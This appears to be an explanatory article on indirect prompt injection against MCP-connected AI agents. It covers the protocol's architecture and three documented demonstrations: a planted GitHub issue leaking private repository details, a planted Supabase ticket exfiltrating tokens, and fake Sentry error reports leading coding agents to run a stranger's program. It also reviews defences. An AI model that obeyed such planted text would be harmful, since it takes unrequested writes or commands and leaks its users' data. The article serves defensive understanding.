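# Unintended actions by AI agents when planted instructions reach their MCP tools

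## How an agent connected to MCP tools comes to act on text it reads

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Anthropic donated it to a fund under the Linux Foundation that December. The standard matters most for AI agents, which are language models that work on a task by choosing and calling tools in a loop. Through MCP, an agent can look up a customer, change a database record, run a program or send an email.

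An agent also reads a great deal of text that its user did not write, such as support tickets, error reports, web pages and the tools' own descriptions. If someone plants an instruction in this text, the agent may carry it out with the same tools it uses for the user's work. The result is an unintended action, which is a tool call that the user did not ask for and the task did not need.

A model without tools cannot act on the text it reads. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes the older arrangement, in which the model suggests a list of steps and "you become its hands", creating the ticket, running the pipeline and sending the email yourself. Granados complains, correctly, that this wastes time. But it also meant that a person saw every step before it happened, so a planted instruction could only produce a bad suggestion.

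### Host, client and server

MCP divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user works in, such as the chat program Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools. For each server, the host creates a client, a connector inside the host that communicates only with that server.

Here, "server" refers to a role, not a location. In examples from the official Model Context Protocol (2026) overview, a server for reading local files runs on the user's computer, while Sentry, which collects error reports from software, runs its server on its own platform.

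A shared standard reduces the number of connectors developers must build. Without one, connecting each of M applications to each of N data sources takes M × N connectors. With MCP, each application and each source implements the protocol once. In *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) credit the protocol with solving this problem but write mostly about the security risks that came with it.

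The language model is separate from the three programs. The host sends it text and receives text back, and the model never connects to a data source directly. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the current specification, makes the host responsible for controlling connections, enforcing security policies and handling the user's consent. The host also keeps the full conversation. A server receives only the information it needs and should not be able to "see into" other servers.

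This isolation stops one server from reading another's data directly. But the host gathers the output of all its servers into one conversation, which the model receives in full, so text that arrived through one server can influence a call to another.

### One task from start to finish

For example, a support worker asks an assistant to summarise a customer's ticket. The host is connected to the company's ticket server, which offers one tool for reading tickets and another for updating them.

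Before the assistant can use either tool, the client requests the server's tool list. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. The host merges the lists from all connected servers into one registry and makes it available in the model's context, which is the text the model uses to produce its next output. The model typically selects a tool based on little besides these names, descriptions and schemas.

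The host adds the worker's request to the context and runs the model. This time the model outputs a tool call, a structured request to run one named tool with given arguments. Here, the call is for the reading tool, with the ticket's number as the argument. The tool does not run until the host passes the call on, and the host may first show an approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm the call. The specification recommends this check but does not require it.

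The client then sends the call to the server, which fetches the ticket and returns its text. The host adds this text to the context and runs the model again on the longer context. The new output may be another tool call, in which case the cycle repeats, or the summary that the worker asked for.

The worker never mentioned the reading tool in this exchange. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them automatically based on the context and the user's prompts. This ability makes agents useful, and it is normal for them to call a tool that the user did not name.

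The server receives little information about why a tool call was made. The protocol has been stateless since a revision in July 2026, so each request stands alone and carries its own protocol version, the client's capabilities and normally the client's identity, along with the tool's name and arguments. None of these standard fields contains the user's original words or the text that led the model to make the call.

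### Three kinds of tool

How much harm an unintended action can do depends mainly on how easily someone can undo the tool's effect (reversibility) and how far that effect spreads (reach).

A write tool, such as the updating tool in the ticket system, creates, changes or deletes stored data. Some writes only add something, such as a new comment, while others destroy existing data. If the system keeps old versions, a colleague who notices a bad edit can restore the record in a minute, but a deletion with no backup is permanent. The direct effect is limited to one data store, though the error affects everyone who relies on the record.

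A process-execution tool starts a program or runs a command on a computer. Programmers routinely use one to have an agent run a project's tests. The tool's description gives little indication of what it can do, because the program it starts can usually do whatever the account behind it can do, including reading files, deleting them and opening network connections. There is no general way to undo these actions. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog describes any agent with unrestrained command access as "one injected instruction away from exfiltration" (moving data somewhere it should not go).

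An external-communication tool sends or publishes content outside the system, as when an assistant emails a customer or posts to a public forum. Its effects are the hardest to undo, even if it leaves the company's own records unchanged, because the sender can't control the recipient's copy.

Some tools belong to more than one kind. A tool that posts a comment on a public issue tracker, for example, both writes a record and publishes it. Servers can label their tools as read-only, as destructive or as reaching an "open world" of outside parties, but the labels are only hints, and a dishonest server can mislabel a tool. According to the same blog post, many servers ship with no labels. Hosts should assume the worst about unlabeled tools, but they vary in how strictly they do so.

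A read-only tool is in none of these groups, yet planted text usually enters through one. The post gives the example of searching a mailbox. The risk of that search depends on the other tools the agent has in the same session. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, and no server's developer can foresee the combination.

### Why planted text can work as an instruction

Prompt injection means putting instructions in a model's input to override or add to what its developer or user asked for. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the instructions, typically to get around the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, someone with no access to the system puts them in material that the model will later process as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre,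 David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV to make a recruiter's screening model approve it.

Planted instructions reach an agent connected to MCP servers mainly through the results that tools return. Tool descriptions, which come from whoever runs the server, also enter the agent's context. Planting instructions in a tool's description or other metadata is called tool poisoning.

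SQL injection is a similar problem in ordinary software, and it has a fix. An attacker types text into a web form, and the database that receives it runs part of it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. David C argues that language models allow no equivalent. A database processes instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far. The worker's request, the tool descriptions and the customer's ticket reach the model as one sequence, and any part of it can affect the prediction.

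Developers use tags to label which text in the sequence comes from the user and which is tool output, and they train models to give tool output less authority. Models learn to take these tags into account, but no separate mechanism enforces them.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how well the convention holds. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a role probe, to predict the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only how the tag changed the activations. They then applied the probes to text written in a user's style but tagged as tool output. If the tag determined the role the probes detected, the probability of "user" should have been close to zero. In three of the models, style outweighed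 the tag, and the probability was between about 79 and 88 per cent.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with this internal confusion, from 2 per cent where the probe measured the least to 70 per cent where it measured the most. The probes need access to a model's internals, so these measurements are not direct evidence about closed commercial models.

Models do not obey every instruction they read. In the same study, most of the models ignored a plain injection in a web page nearly every time. A model could do this by recognising that the text came from a tool and so carries no authority, which would protect it however the text was phrased. Or it might have learned during training to recognise familiar attacks, in which case new kinds could still succeed. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mainly on recognising familiar attacks, and they point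 to human testers who regularly defeat models with near-perfect benchmark scores. David C expects that developers may never fully eliminate this weakness, and advises organisations to plan for some injections getting through.

### A ticket summary that also edits a record

Suppose the customer's message in the support ticket contains a real complaint and a sentence asking any AI assistant that handles the ticket to raise its priority. The support worker has not seen this sentence and asks for a summary as before.

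The first cycle runs as it did earlier. The model produces a call to the reading tool, the server returns the ticket, and the host adds the text to the context. The context now contains the worker's request for a summary, the customer's request to change the priority, and the description of a tool that changes tickets. If the model gives the customer's request no authority, it writes the summary and stops, but if it treats the request as part of the job, it produces a second call, to the updating tool.

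If the host requires approval, the worker sees the proposed edit and can refuse it. If the worker or an administrator has set such calls to run automatically, the client sends the edit straight to the server. The server confirms that the account has permission to update tickets and changes the priority. The model then writes its summary, which may be accurate.

The edit in this example is trivial and a colleague could reverse it at once, but the sequence would be the same for a serious one. The customer sent an ordinary message to the support desk, without an account on the system or a stolen password, and no program had a bug in the usual sense.

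### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

Security engineers have long called this pattern a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks it. In the example, the assistant is the deputy. The worker may change priorities and the customer may not, but the assistant acts with the worker's permissions even when its call serves the customer. The server's access check cannot catch this, because the account behind the request has permission.

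*Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) linked prompt injection to MCP within months of the protocol's release. Simon Willison, a software developer, popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022. He wrote that the weakness is present whenever a developer gives tools to a model that may process untrusted text, with or without MCP. MCP makes it easier for users to put such a system together.

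Programmers can usually repair a classical confused deputy, for example by making it check on whose behalf each request is made. David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", since the component that would have to make this check is the one that mixes up its sources. He concludes that anyone designing such a system should assume an attacker could do as much harm as its tools allow, as though the attacker had direct access to them.

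Willison's best-known contribution is a test for one kind of damage. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities which together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally

The untrusted content carries the instruction, the access gives the agent data worth stealing, and the communication lets it send that data out. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as a means of communication, not only obvious ones such as email.

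The trifecta tests only for the risk of data theft. The ticket assistant had no tool for sending private information out of the company, and none left, but the record still changed. A destructive write needs only untrusted text and a write tool. Similarly, an agent that reads untrusted text and can run programs can wreck a machine without sending any data. Cutting off external communication breaks the trifecta and addresses leaks, but it doesn't stop an agent from changing an organisation's records.

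In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison wrote that the trifecta covers only exfiltration and that other risks from agents with tools can be nastier, and he welcomed a broader rule from Meta. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) holds that an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. Including state changes extends the rule to write tools and much of what process-execution tools do.

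Willison soon added an objection to his post. Meta's diagram marks an agent as safe if it combines untrustworthy inputs with the power to change state but has no sensitive access, and he argued that this combination can do harm by itself. Much of the disagreement depends on how broadly one reads "sensitive systems". If a company's ticket database counts, the assistant in the example has all three properties and Meta's rule already requires supervision. If the phrase covers only confidential or critical systems, the rule allows the assistant to run unsupervised, and Willison's objection applies. The broad reading seems better for business records, since a company can depend heavily on data that isn't secret.

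### What "without user initiation" means

The support worker started a task, and the agent added the edit, which the worker had not initiated. People often describe such cases by saying that the agent acted without the user initiating anything, but that is usually not literally true.

Checking whether the user requested a particular call is also not enough, because agents routinely make calls that users didn't request. The worker never asked the assistant to open the ticket, but the assistant had to open it to summarise it. Only the edit is an unintended action, because it did not serve the task.

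Approval does not prove that the user intended an action either. If the worker had clicked "allow" without reading the edit, they would have nominally consented to it, but it would still have come from the customer. Meta lists users blindly confirming warnings among the ways a system that satisfies its rule can fail. Gaire and colleagues report that human approval is the primary and often the only defence against such actions, so if the worker approves carelessly, nothing else may stop the planted text from changing the database.

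Some agents run with nobody present, started by a schedule or an incoming message. A company might have one sort each new ticket as it arrives, or check error reports every night. No one is there to answer an approval prompt unless the agent stops and waits, and Meta concedes that human approval can be "disruptive or ineffective" for background processes. When an outsider's message starts the agent, the outsider can also supply the text it works on. These agents literally act without user initiation, so evidence about an assistant with a user at the keyboard does not automatically apply to them.

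An agent can also take an unintended action through plain error, without any planted instructions, as when an assistant confuses two numbers and updates the wrong ticket. In their survey, Gaire and colleagues separate hostile attacks from such failures but warn that the distinction blurs in practice, since an attack often works by inducing what looks like an honest mistake. The damaged record may look identical in both cases. To attribute the action to injection, an investigator has to find text in the agent's context that called for it. Even that does not prove injection, because a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. A stronger test is to run the task repeatedly in a safe copy of the system, with and without the suspect text, and compare how often the action appears.

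## Planted tickets and issues that led to database and repository writes

In mid-2025, security researchers published two demonstrations that closely resemble the support-ticket example but end in more serious harm. In one, an agent copied private information into a public code repository. In the other, an agent copied secret keys from a company's database into a customer's support ticket. Each agent used the service's official MCP server, and neither server was malicious or compromised. The only hostile input was text that an outsider submitted through the normal channel.

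### An issue in a public GitHub repository

A GitHub repository holds a software project's files and their history. On a public repository, anyone with an account can normally open an issue, which is a post that reports a bug or asks for a change. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent read these issues, read and edit files, and open pull requests, which are proposed changes that a maintainer can accept or reject.

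*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) reports a test by Invariant Labs, a Zurich security company. The researchers set up a demonstration account with one public repository, containing a simple Pacman game, and several private ones, containing personal projects and sensitive details about the account's owner. They then posted an issue with planted instructions on the public repository. The test used Claude Desktop as the host and Claude 4 Opus, which Anthropic had released that month, as the model.

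The user made an ordinary request about the public repository's open issues. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University (Ntousakis, 2026), describes the tool calls that followed. The agent listed the issues, which brought the planted text into its context. It then listed every repository the account could reach, read the introductory file in each, and wrote what it found into the public repository. In Invariant's test, the agent did this by opening a pull request that named private repositories and gave the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

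A pull request is usually a cautious way to write to a repository, because the project's files don't change until a maintainer accepts it. Requiring a maintainer's approval did not help here, because anyone can read a pull request on a public repository as soon as it opens.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs note that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but they do not say which setting their test used. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, developers can avoid the problem by checking each action carefully, but this is harder than it sounds. In Ntousakis's version, the user asks the agent to resolve the issues and so expects a pull request to the public repository. The first suspicious calls are those that read private repositories, and people tend to think reading is harmless.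 A user who missed those calls would have to read the text of the pull request to catch the leak.

This was a test on the researchers' own account, and nobody has tied it to a real theft. Invariant Labs call it a "critical vulnerability" affecting GitHub's server, but they also say that the server's code is not at fault and that GitHub cannot patch the problem alone. heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* likewise describes a proof of concept that uses no bug in the server. The sequence worked with a leading model of May 2025, but we can't tell from a single demonstration how often it would succeed.

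### Why the account's permissions mattered

The task involved only one repository, but the agent could read the others because the server has whatever access the user's credential allows, and this credential also covered the private repositories. If it had covered only the game's repository, the planted issue might still have misled the agent into making an unwanted change there, but the agent would not have had access to the salary it published.

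GitHub lets users create such a narrow credential with fine-grained access tokens, which can be limited to selected repositories. Its older "classic" tokens can cover every repository the owner can reach. In the server's documentation, GitHub (2026) advises users to grant only necessary permissions and to keep separate tokens for different projects. But a broad token is convenient for someone who works on many projects, and it lets the agent do more.

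Invariant Labs acknowledges this trade-off and proposes a rule that works with a broad token. Once an agent has used one repository in a session, the rule blocks calls to any other. The company sells software that enforces such rules. In the test, the rule would have stopped the agent at the first private repository. It would also block legitimate work, such as copying a fix from one project to another, and it would not protect the repository the agent was already using.

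The US National Security Agency (NSA) included the case in its guidance a year later. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) says that the user "grants blanket access" to the server's tools, which may then read and write across both public and private repositories, and that narrower permissions would limit them to specific repositories or operations. This describes the permissions problem well, although users can avoid the problem with a narrower token.

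The NSA then wrongly attributes the leak to "malicious or compromised tools". It cites Invariant Labs, who stress that the attack works even with fully trusted tools. The mistake points organisations to the wrong remedy. A company could inspect every server it installs, confirm that GitHub's is genuine, and still be exposed to the next planted issue.

### What GitHub changed afterwards

GitHub has since added several protections, which act at different points in the sequence.

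In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning the inputs of tool calls that involve public repositories. If the scanner finds a secret, such as a password or an access key, the server blocks the call, though users can often override the block. This protection is now on by default for public repositories and for private ones covered by GitHub's paid security product. GitHub presented the scanner partly as a defence against prompt injection and acknowledged that it would not stop leaks of other data. Invariant's pull request exposed a salary and a plan to move abroad, which are not secrets in this sense, so the scanner would probably not have blocked it.

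In September, GitHub (2025) made a sign-in system with short-lived credentials generally available as an alternative to access tokens. These credentials give a thief less time to use a stolen copy, but an agent that follows planted instructions doesn't need to steal one because it already uses the user's valid credential.

In December, GitHub (2025) began removing invisible characters and other hidden content from issues and pull requests by default before the model receives them, so a maintainer looking at the page is more likely to see whatever the model will read. This filtering does not remove instructions written in plain view.

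When a user turns on the other change, lockdown mode, the server returns content from public repositories only if its author has push access, meaning permission to change the repository's files. Of GitHub's changes, this one most directly addresses the Invariant case, because it is meant to keep a stranger's issue out of the agent's context. But in many public projects, strangers report most of the bugs. A maintainer who wants an agent to sort those reports can't do that in lockdown mode, which may be why GitHub leaves it off by default.

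Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) reports an independent test that found a further limit. With lockdown on, a developer requested two issues from a public repository on which they were not a collaborator. The server correctly refused an issue by an outsider, but it also refused one by someone who appeared to have push access. According to both error messages, the server had been unable to look up the author's permissions. The test therefore shows that the server refuses content when it cannot check the author, but not whether lockdown can separate trusted authors from outsiders. Refusing is the safer way to fail, but it makes the mode useful mainly to people working on their own projects. An advisory listed as Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* describes the opposite error, in which lockdown could let untrusted content through on a server shared by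 several users.

GitHub has also started on a more general approach. One component of its server, documented in pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), defines labels that mark a tool's output as public or private and as trusted or untrusted, but leaves enforcement to a separate service. According to Microsoft's *Information flow control*, such labels stay with the data from one tool call to the next, and a policy engine checks them before each call runs. A policy could let an agent read private files and write to public repositories, but not move data from one to the other.

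Ntousakis built a simpler version, a gateway between the host and its servers that labels each tool instead of each piece of data. GitHub's file-reading tool is a problem for this design because it reads both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests splitting it into two tools or having it report whether the repository is public or private each time.

### A support ticket in a Supabase database

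Supabase provides databases for websites and apps, and Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. In mid-2025, the AI security company General Analysis showed how a customer's message could make a developer's Cursor agent leak data from a Supabase database. Willison (2025) summarised the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, and Weights & Biases' *Defending against MCP prompt injection attacks* describes the surrounding system in more detail.

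The system was a typical support desk. Customers submitted tickets through a website, and their messages went into a database. The same database had a table of integration tokens, which are keys that let the company's software use other services.

Row-level security, a database feature that applies access rules to each row of a table, limited customers to their own tickets and support staff to those assigned to them or their team. The developer's agent, however, connected with a credential called the service role, which is exempt from these rules. Customers' messages therefore reached an agent with access to the whole database.

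The attacker submitted a support ticket containing planted instructions. When a developer later asked the agent to list the latest tickets, the agent read the messages, queried the table of integration tokens, and added the contents to the attacker's ticket as a new message. The attacker could then read the tokens by opening the ticket. Row-level security did not fail, because the attacker's customer account could still read only its own ticket.

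GitHub's server has separate tools for reading an issue and opening a pull request, so an approval prompt at least shows a new tool name when the agent begins to write. The Supabase agent used SQL queries for everything, so requesting the tickets, stealing the tokens and writing to the ticket differed only in the text of the query. A developer who approved the first query and then told Cursor to stop asking would have approved the others too.

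Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that most clients, including Cursor, ask the user to approve each tool call. It recommends keeping this setting on but warns that users will tire of the prompts and that part of a call may be off screen. Neither Supabase nor Willison says whether the developer in the test approved each query. The developer had asked for a list of tickets, and the agent could return an accurate list even if it had also leaked the tokens.

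This case was also a test. Supabase stated in September 2025 that there had been no reported incident of a customer losing data through MCP. Incidents could still have gone unreported, since a company might not notice a few extra queries from a valid credential.

### How Supabase replied

In the same post, Bil Harmer of Supabase objected to the claim that MCP "bypasses" row-level security. Harmer wrote that the rules remain fully enforced, though a server may operate with higher privilege, as this one did. The database enforced its rules, but they did not apply to the agent. General Analysis had made its claim about the credential, and the two sides agree on that point.

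Harmer first disputed the way General Analysis had set up the server, which no security team would have approved. He then accepted that many people who build apps with AI have no security team and develop directly on their production database, the one their live service uses.

Supabase had first tried to make the model resist planted instructions. It wrapped query results in text warning the model not to follow any commands inside them, checked that weaker models also ignored the attack, and experimented with a classifier to detect dangerous content. Harmer reports that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

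Supabase's main advice is now to keep agents away from production data. A developer can connect the agent to a development database or to a copy with the personal details removed. A planted ticket might still mislead the agent there, but the agent would have nothing sensitive to leak unless someone had copied live keys along with the test data. This advice suits the server's stated purpose of helping developers build and test applications, but it is less useful to a company that wants an agent to work on its real tickets.

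Supabase also lets users confine the agent to one project (project scoping) and choose which sets of tools it gets (feature groups). Project scoping would not have prevented this leak, because the tickets and the tokens were in the same database. Leaving out the database tools would have prevented it, but then the agent could not have listed the tickets.

In September 2025, Harmer announced plans for access tokens with finer permissions and a "production mode" that would restrict riskier behaviour around real customer data. Supabase has since launched a hosted server. In a forum post, *Update Supabase MCP listing to use remote server*, a member of its team recommends it because users can sign in without storing an access token in a configuration file. This protects the token but doesn't limit what the agent can do. According to Scalekit, which sells a competing connector, the hosted server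 still has no fine-grained permissions, and an application that signs in gets write access to everything. In May 2026, Tiny Core Studios concluded in *Supabase MCP Puts Agent Permissions In The Product Surface* that the server's value depends on project scoping, feature-level controls and read-only mode.

### What read-only mode does and does not prevent

Both companies offer a read-only mode. In this mode, GitHub's server provides only read tools, even if the user has requested a write tool by name, and Supabase's server rejects any query that would change the database. GitHub's users have to turn the mode on. Supabase's documentation already recommended it in a sample configuration when Willison wrote his post.

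Read-only mode would have blocked the last step of both attacks, in which the GitHub agent opened a pull request and the Supabase agent added a message to the ticket. It also protects against simpler damage, such as an agent deleting a table or overwriting a customer's record.

How much read-only mode gets in the way depends on the task. The Supabase developer only wanted a list of tickets, so read-only mode would have stopped the leak without interfering with the work. The GitHub user in Ntousakis's version wanted the agent to resolve issues, which requires write access. A narrower credential is the better protection for that kind of task.

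However, an agent in read-only mode still reads the planted text, may follow it, and can fetch any private data its credential allows. In the Supabase case, the agent could have included the tokens in its answer to the developer. That alone would be a minor leak, since the developer already has access to them, but the tokens would also be in the agent's context, and the agent could pass them to another tool.

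The main weakness of read-only mode is that it applies to one server, while an agent often has several. An agent that can also send email or make web requests can read from the protected database and send the data out that way. Willison says read-only mode stops the attacker from getting data back through the database, but he still considers the risk enormous and urged Supabase to warn users more explicitly. Supabase calls prompt injection the "number one concern" even in read-only mode.

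Read-only settings can also fail. Datadog Security Labs found that a reference server for PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, could run arbitrary SQL statements despite its read-only design. Giving the server a database account without write permission is more reliable, because the database will then reject a change even if the server lets it through.

### When a write also sends data out

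One agent proposed a change to a file and the other added a row to a table. Neither used a tool for sending messages. In most places these ordinary writes would have stayed inside the organisation, but here they became disclosures because anyone could read the public repository and the attacker could read the ticket.

This makes the danger easy to miss in a review of an agent's tools. A reviewer checking for the lethal trifecta might find no email or web access and conclude that the agent can't communicate with the outside world. Willison did recognise the database write as a form of communication, and pointed out that the Supabase server, like GitHub's, supplied all three parts of the trifecta on its own. Most such attacks had relied on users combining several servers. Meta's Rule of Two, which also covers state changes, would have flagged both agents as well.

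A tool's name does not show whether a write will stay internal or be published, because the same tool can do both. An agent that adds a file to a private repository makes an internal edit, but adding the file to a public repository publishes it. A support database may store staff notes and replies to customers in neighbouring tables, or in the same table with a field that distinguishes them. To judge the risk, a reviewer has to know who can read each place the agent can write to. Many business records have some readers outside the company, such as a supplier with access to a shared document.

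Anything an agent writes to a private repository can also become public later, because making a repository public normally exposes its existing contents and history.

Disclosure also makes the action harder to undo. The developer could restore the database in seconds by deleting the message from the ticket, but the customer might already have copied the tokens. The company would then have to cancel each token and replace it at every service it gave access to. The GitHub user could close the pull request, but anyone who had read it would still know the user's salary and plan to move abroad, which can't be replaced as tokens can.

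## Fake error reports that led coding agents to run commands

The GitHub and Supabase agents leaked data with tools that could only read and write within one service. Coding agents can usually also run programs on a developer's computer. In June 2026, the Israeli company Tenet Security reported that a fake error report could lead such an agent to download and run a stranger's program. Tenet named the attack "agentjacking" and tested it on Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenAI's Codex.

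Tenet sells security software for AI agents, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported its commercial launch on 17 June, about a week after the study came out.

### Why Sentry accepts reports from anyone

The fake reports went through Sentry, an error-reporting service. When a web page fails in a visitor's browser, code on the page sends Sentry the error message, where the code failed, and some of the visitor's recent actions. The website's engineers use these reports to find the fault.

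Because the report comes from a stranger's browser, Sentry gives each project a key that lets its holder submit reports but not read them. Every visitor's browser needs this key, so it can't be secret, and Sentry tells customers that publishing it is safe. If Sentry required a login instead, it would lose most reports from ordinary visitors.

The same key lets anyone report an error that never happened and write most of the report's text. When only engineers read the reports, a fake one could waste their time but couldn't do anything by itself. Sentry's MCP server now passes these reports to agents, which may be able to run commands.

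Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) says that an agent, unlike a developer, cannot verify whether a report came from a real crash. This is a little too strong, since a coding agent can look for the fault in the source code. But in Tenet's tests, agents often followed the report's advice instead.

### From a bug fix to a stranger's program

The developer asked the agent to fix the unresolved errors in Sentry. The agent called Sentry's MCP server, which returned the fake report along with any real ones. The fake report contained what looked like Sentry's own advice to resolve the error by running a diagnostic program. The agent then used its command-line tool to download the program from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and run it under the developer's account.

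Sentry's server supplied only text, and the coding agent provided the ability to run commands. A company that reviewed only the Sentry connection would have found a harmless-looking source of error reports. Limiting the agent to read-only access to Sentry would not have helped, because the attack only required it to read the report.

The program was Tenet's own and did no damage. It checked what it could reach on the machine and reported back to the researchers. According to The Hacker News (2026), a hostile program could have taken data including environment variables (settings in which developers often keep passwords and keys), Git credentials and the addresses of private repositories. An attacker with stolen cloud keys could then reach the company's live systems. The GitHub user could have limited the damage by using a narrower token, but this program could use the developer's whole account.

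An approval prompt is also harder to judge here than in the support-ticket example, because a developer who asks for a bug fix expects the agent to run programs, while a worker who asks for a summary has no reason to expect an edit. The call was still unintended, since the reported error didn't exist and the program did nothing to fix a bug. But to see this, the developer would have had to notice that the package name was unfamiliar.

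### What Tenet's three numbers count

Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose Sentry projects would accept a fake report. *Agentjacking* (2026), an essay addressed to Claude Code users, adds that 71 of them run websites among the world's million most popular. Sentry accepts public reports by design, so most of the 2,388 are customers using the service as intended. An attack also requires a developer there to have connected an agent to Sentry, to ask it about errors and to let it run commands. Tenet's count doesn't show how many of the organisations meet these conditions. The total number of exposed organisations could be higher, because Tenet presents 2,388 as the number it found.

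Tenet says that more than 100 agents acted on the fake reports "in controlled testing", at organisations ranging from independent developers to a Fortune 500 company. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, the agents ran Tenet's test program on Windows and macOS and in automated cloud pipelines, during a validation period that ended on 17 June.

At least some of these machines were in real use. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI 程式開發工具 Claude Code 遭「代理劫持」 數千企業資料恐外洩* (2026) reports that the researchers found live cloud keys and private repository addresses in one hijacked Claude Code environment. These executions are therefore stronger evidence than the GitHub case, where researchers used an account they had set up themselves. They are still tests, since Tenet wrote both the fake error report and the program the agents ran.

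The third number, an 85 per cent success rate, is the hardest to interpret because the accounts disagree about its denominator. The Hacker News says Tenet tested over 100 organisations and succeeded 85 per cent of the time "against injected errors". The essay for Claude Code users says 85 per cent of attack attempts succeeded, across more than 100 agent instances. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* applies the rate to Claude Code, Cursor and Codex together, while Callahan's *Agentjacking* (2026) applies it to Claude Code alone.

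These versions can't all be right. If Tenet made 100 attempts, about 85 agents ran the program, which is fewer than the "more than 100" it reports. If 100 agents ran it, one per attempt, Tenet must have made about 118 attempts. Without the number of attempts, readers also can't tell how the rate differed between the three products, or between agents that had to ask before running a command and agents that didn't.

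Failures are also hard to count, because Tenet's program reported back only when it ran. Tenet would have received nothing from an agent that ignored the fake report, or from a company where no agent opened it. To calculate a success rate, Tenet needed another way to learn of failures, such as help from the organisations or a separate laboratory test. Pinggy (2026), a software company's blog, describes the organisations as consenting and says that most failures were agents that stopped to ask for confirmation. If so, the 85 per cent success rate partly measures how many agents had permission to run commands without asking.

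The rate most plausibly covers only attempts in which an agent read the fake report. It certainly doesn't mean that 85 per cent of the exposed organisations were compromised. Hyrax's *Agentjacking is operational* (2026) wrongly applies the rate to all the exposed organisations in its summary, which says Tenet confirmed 85 per cent exploitation "across 2,388 exposed orgs", but its main text correctly gives the tested group as just over 100 organisations.

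### Warnings that did not stop the agents

Tenet also tried the obvious remedy of telling agents, in their standing instructions, to ignore untrusted data. Agents ran the program anyway.

In an interview with TechSpective (2026), Barak Sternberg, one of the researchers, attributed this to how agents investigate problems. He said that when an agent sees what looks like a real fault, it works out a fix and treats the fix as its own conclusion. A warning about outside data then has no effect because the agent no longer regards the fix as coming from outside. This is Sternberg's interpretation, and nobody measured it inside the models.

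Fake error reports appear to work differently from the role confusion that Ye and colleagues studied, because the coding agent doesn't have to mistake tool output for the user's words. It can correctly recognise the report as Sentry's output and still follow it, because the developer asked it to work from Sentry's output. A blanket warning against trusting the reports conflicts with that task. An agent could in principle use a report to help find the fault without running whatever program the report recommends, but it would have to judge each piece of advice, and a general warning doesn't tell it how.

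Tenet concludes that developers cannot fix the problem with a better prompt. The tests show that a company shouldn't rely on one, but not that warnings are useless, because accounts of the study don't give the attack's success rate separately for agents that had been warned. Supabase's similar warnings did reduce the risk.

Tenet later released a free set of protective configurations for Cursor and Claude Code. According to Callahan, they treat content from MCP servers as untrusted and require a person's approval before the agent runs commands from outside sources. The first measure resembles the instructions that had already failed, so most of the protection presumably comes from the second. The host has to enforce that approval, because if it is only another instruction, the model may not follow it either.

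### Why security software raised no alarm

Tenet says its attack passed three kinds of security software that companies normally use to protect developers' machines. Firewalls filter network traffic, identity systems check whether an account has permission for an action, and endpoint detection software watches each computer for suspicious programs and behaviour.

Each step gave the company's security products little reason to block it. The fake report was sent to Sentry, not to the company, so the company's firewall had no chance to stop the submission. The agent then fetched the report over an approved connection with a valid credential. Downloading a package from npm is routine for JavaScript developers, and the identity system recorded the right person's account running a program on that person's computer. Tenet calls this an "Authorized Intent Chain", meaning that the company's rules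 permit every step although nobody at the company wants the result. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, and here the borrowed authority is a developer's whole account. The agent's own processing connects the error report to the command, and the security products don't examine that processing.

Tenet goes further and says there is "nothing malicious to detect". That was largely true of its test, which used a new and harmless program. A real thief's program would have to collect credentials and send them somewhere, and endpoint software might detect that behaviour, or recognise the program if it was already known to be malicious. The test shows that these products don't detect an agent following a stranger's instructions, but it is weaker evidence that they would miss the theft that followed.

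Ordinary restrictions on the agent might also have interrupted the attack. *Agentjacking* (2026), a guide to defences for Codex users, reviews Codex's existing network settings, approval settings and sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and connections a program can use. It finds none of them sufficient alone. Hyrax reports that Tenet's attack reached a sandboxed Codex agent in an automated build pipeline, and says it bypassed the network restrictions entirely because the planted text came in with data the agent was supposed to read. That explains how the instruction got in, but the agent still had to download the program and the program had to report back, so the sandbox presumably allowed some outgoing connections that a stricter one would have blocked.

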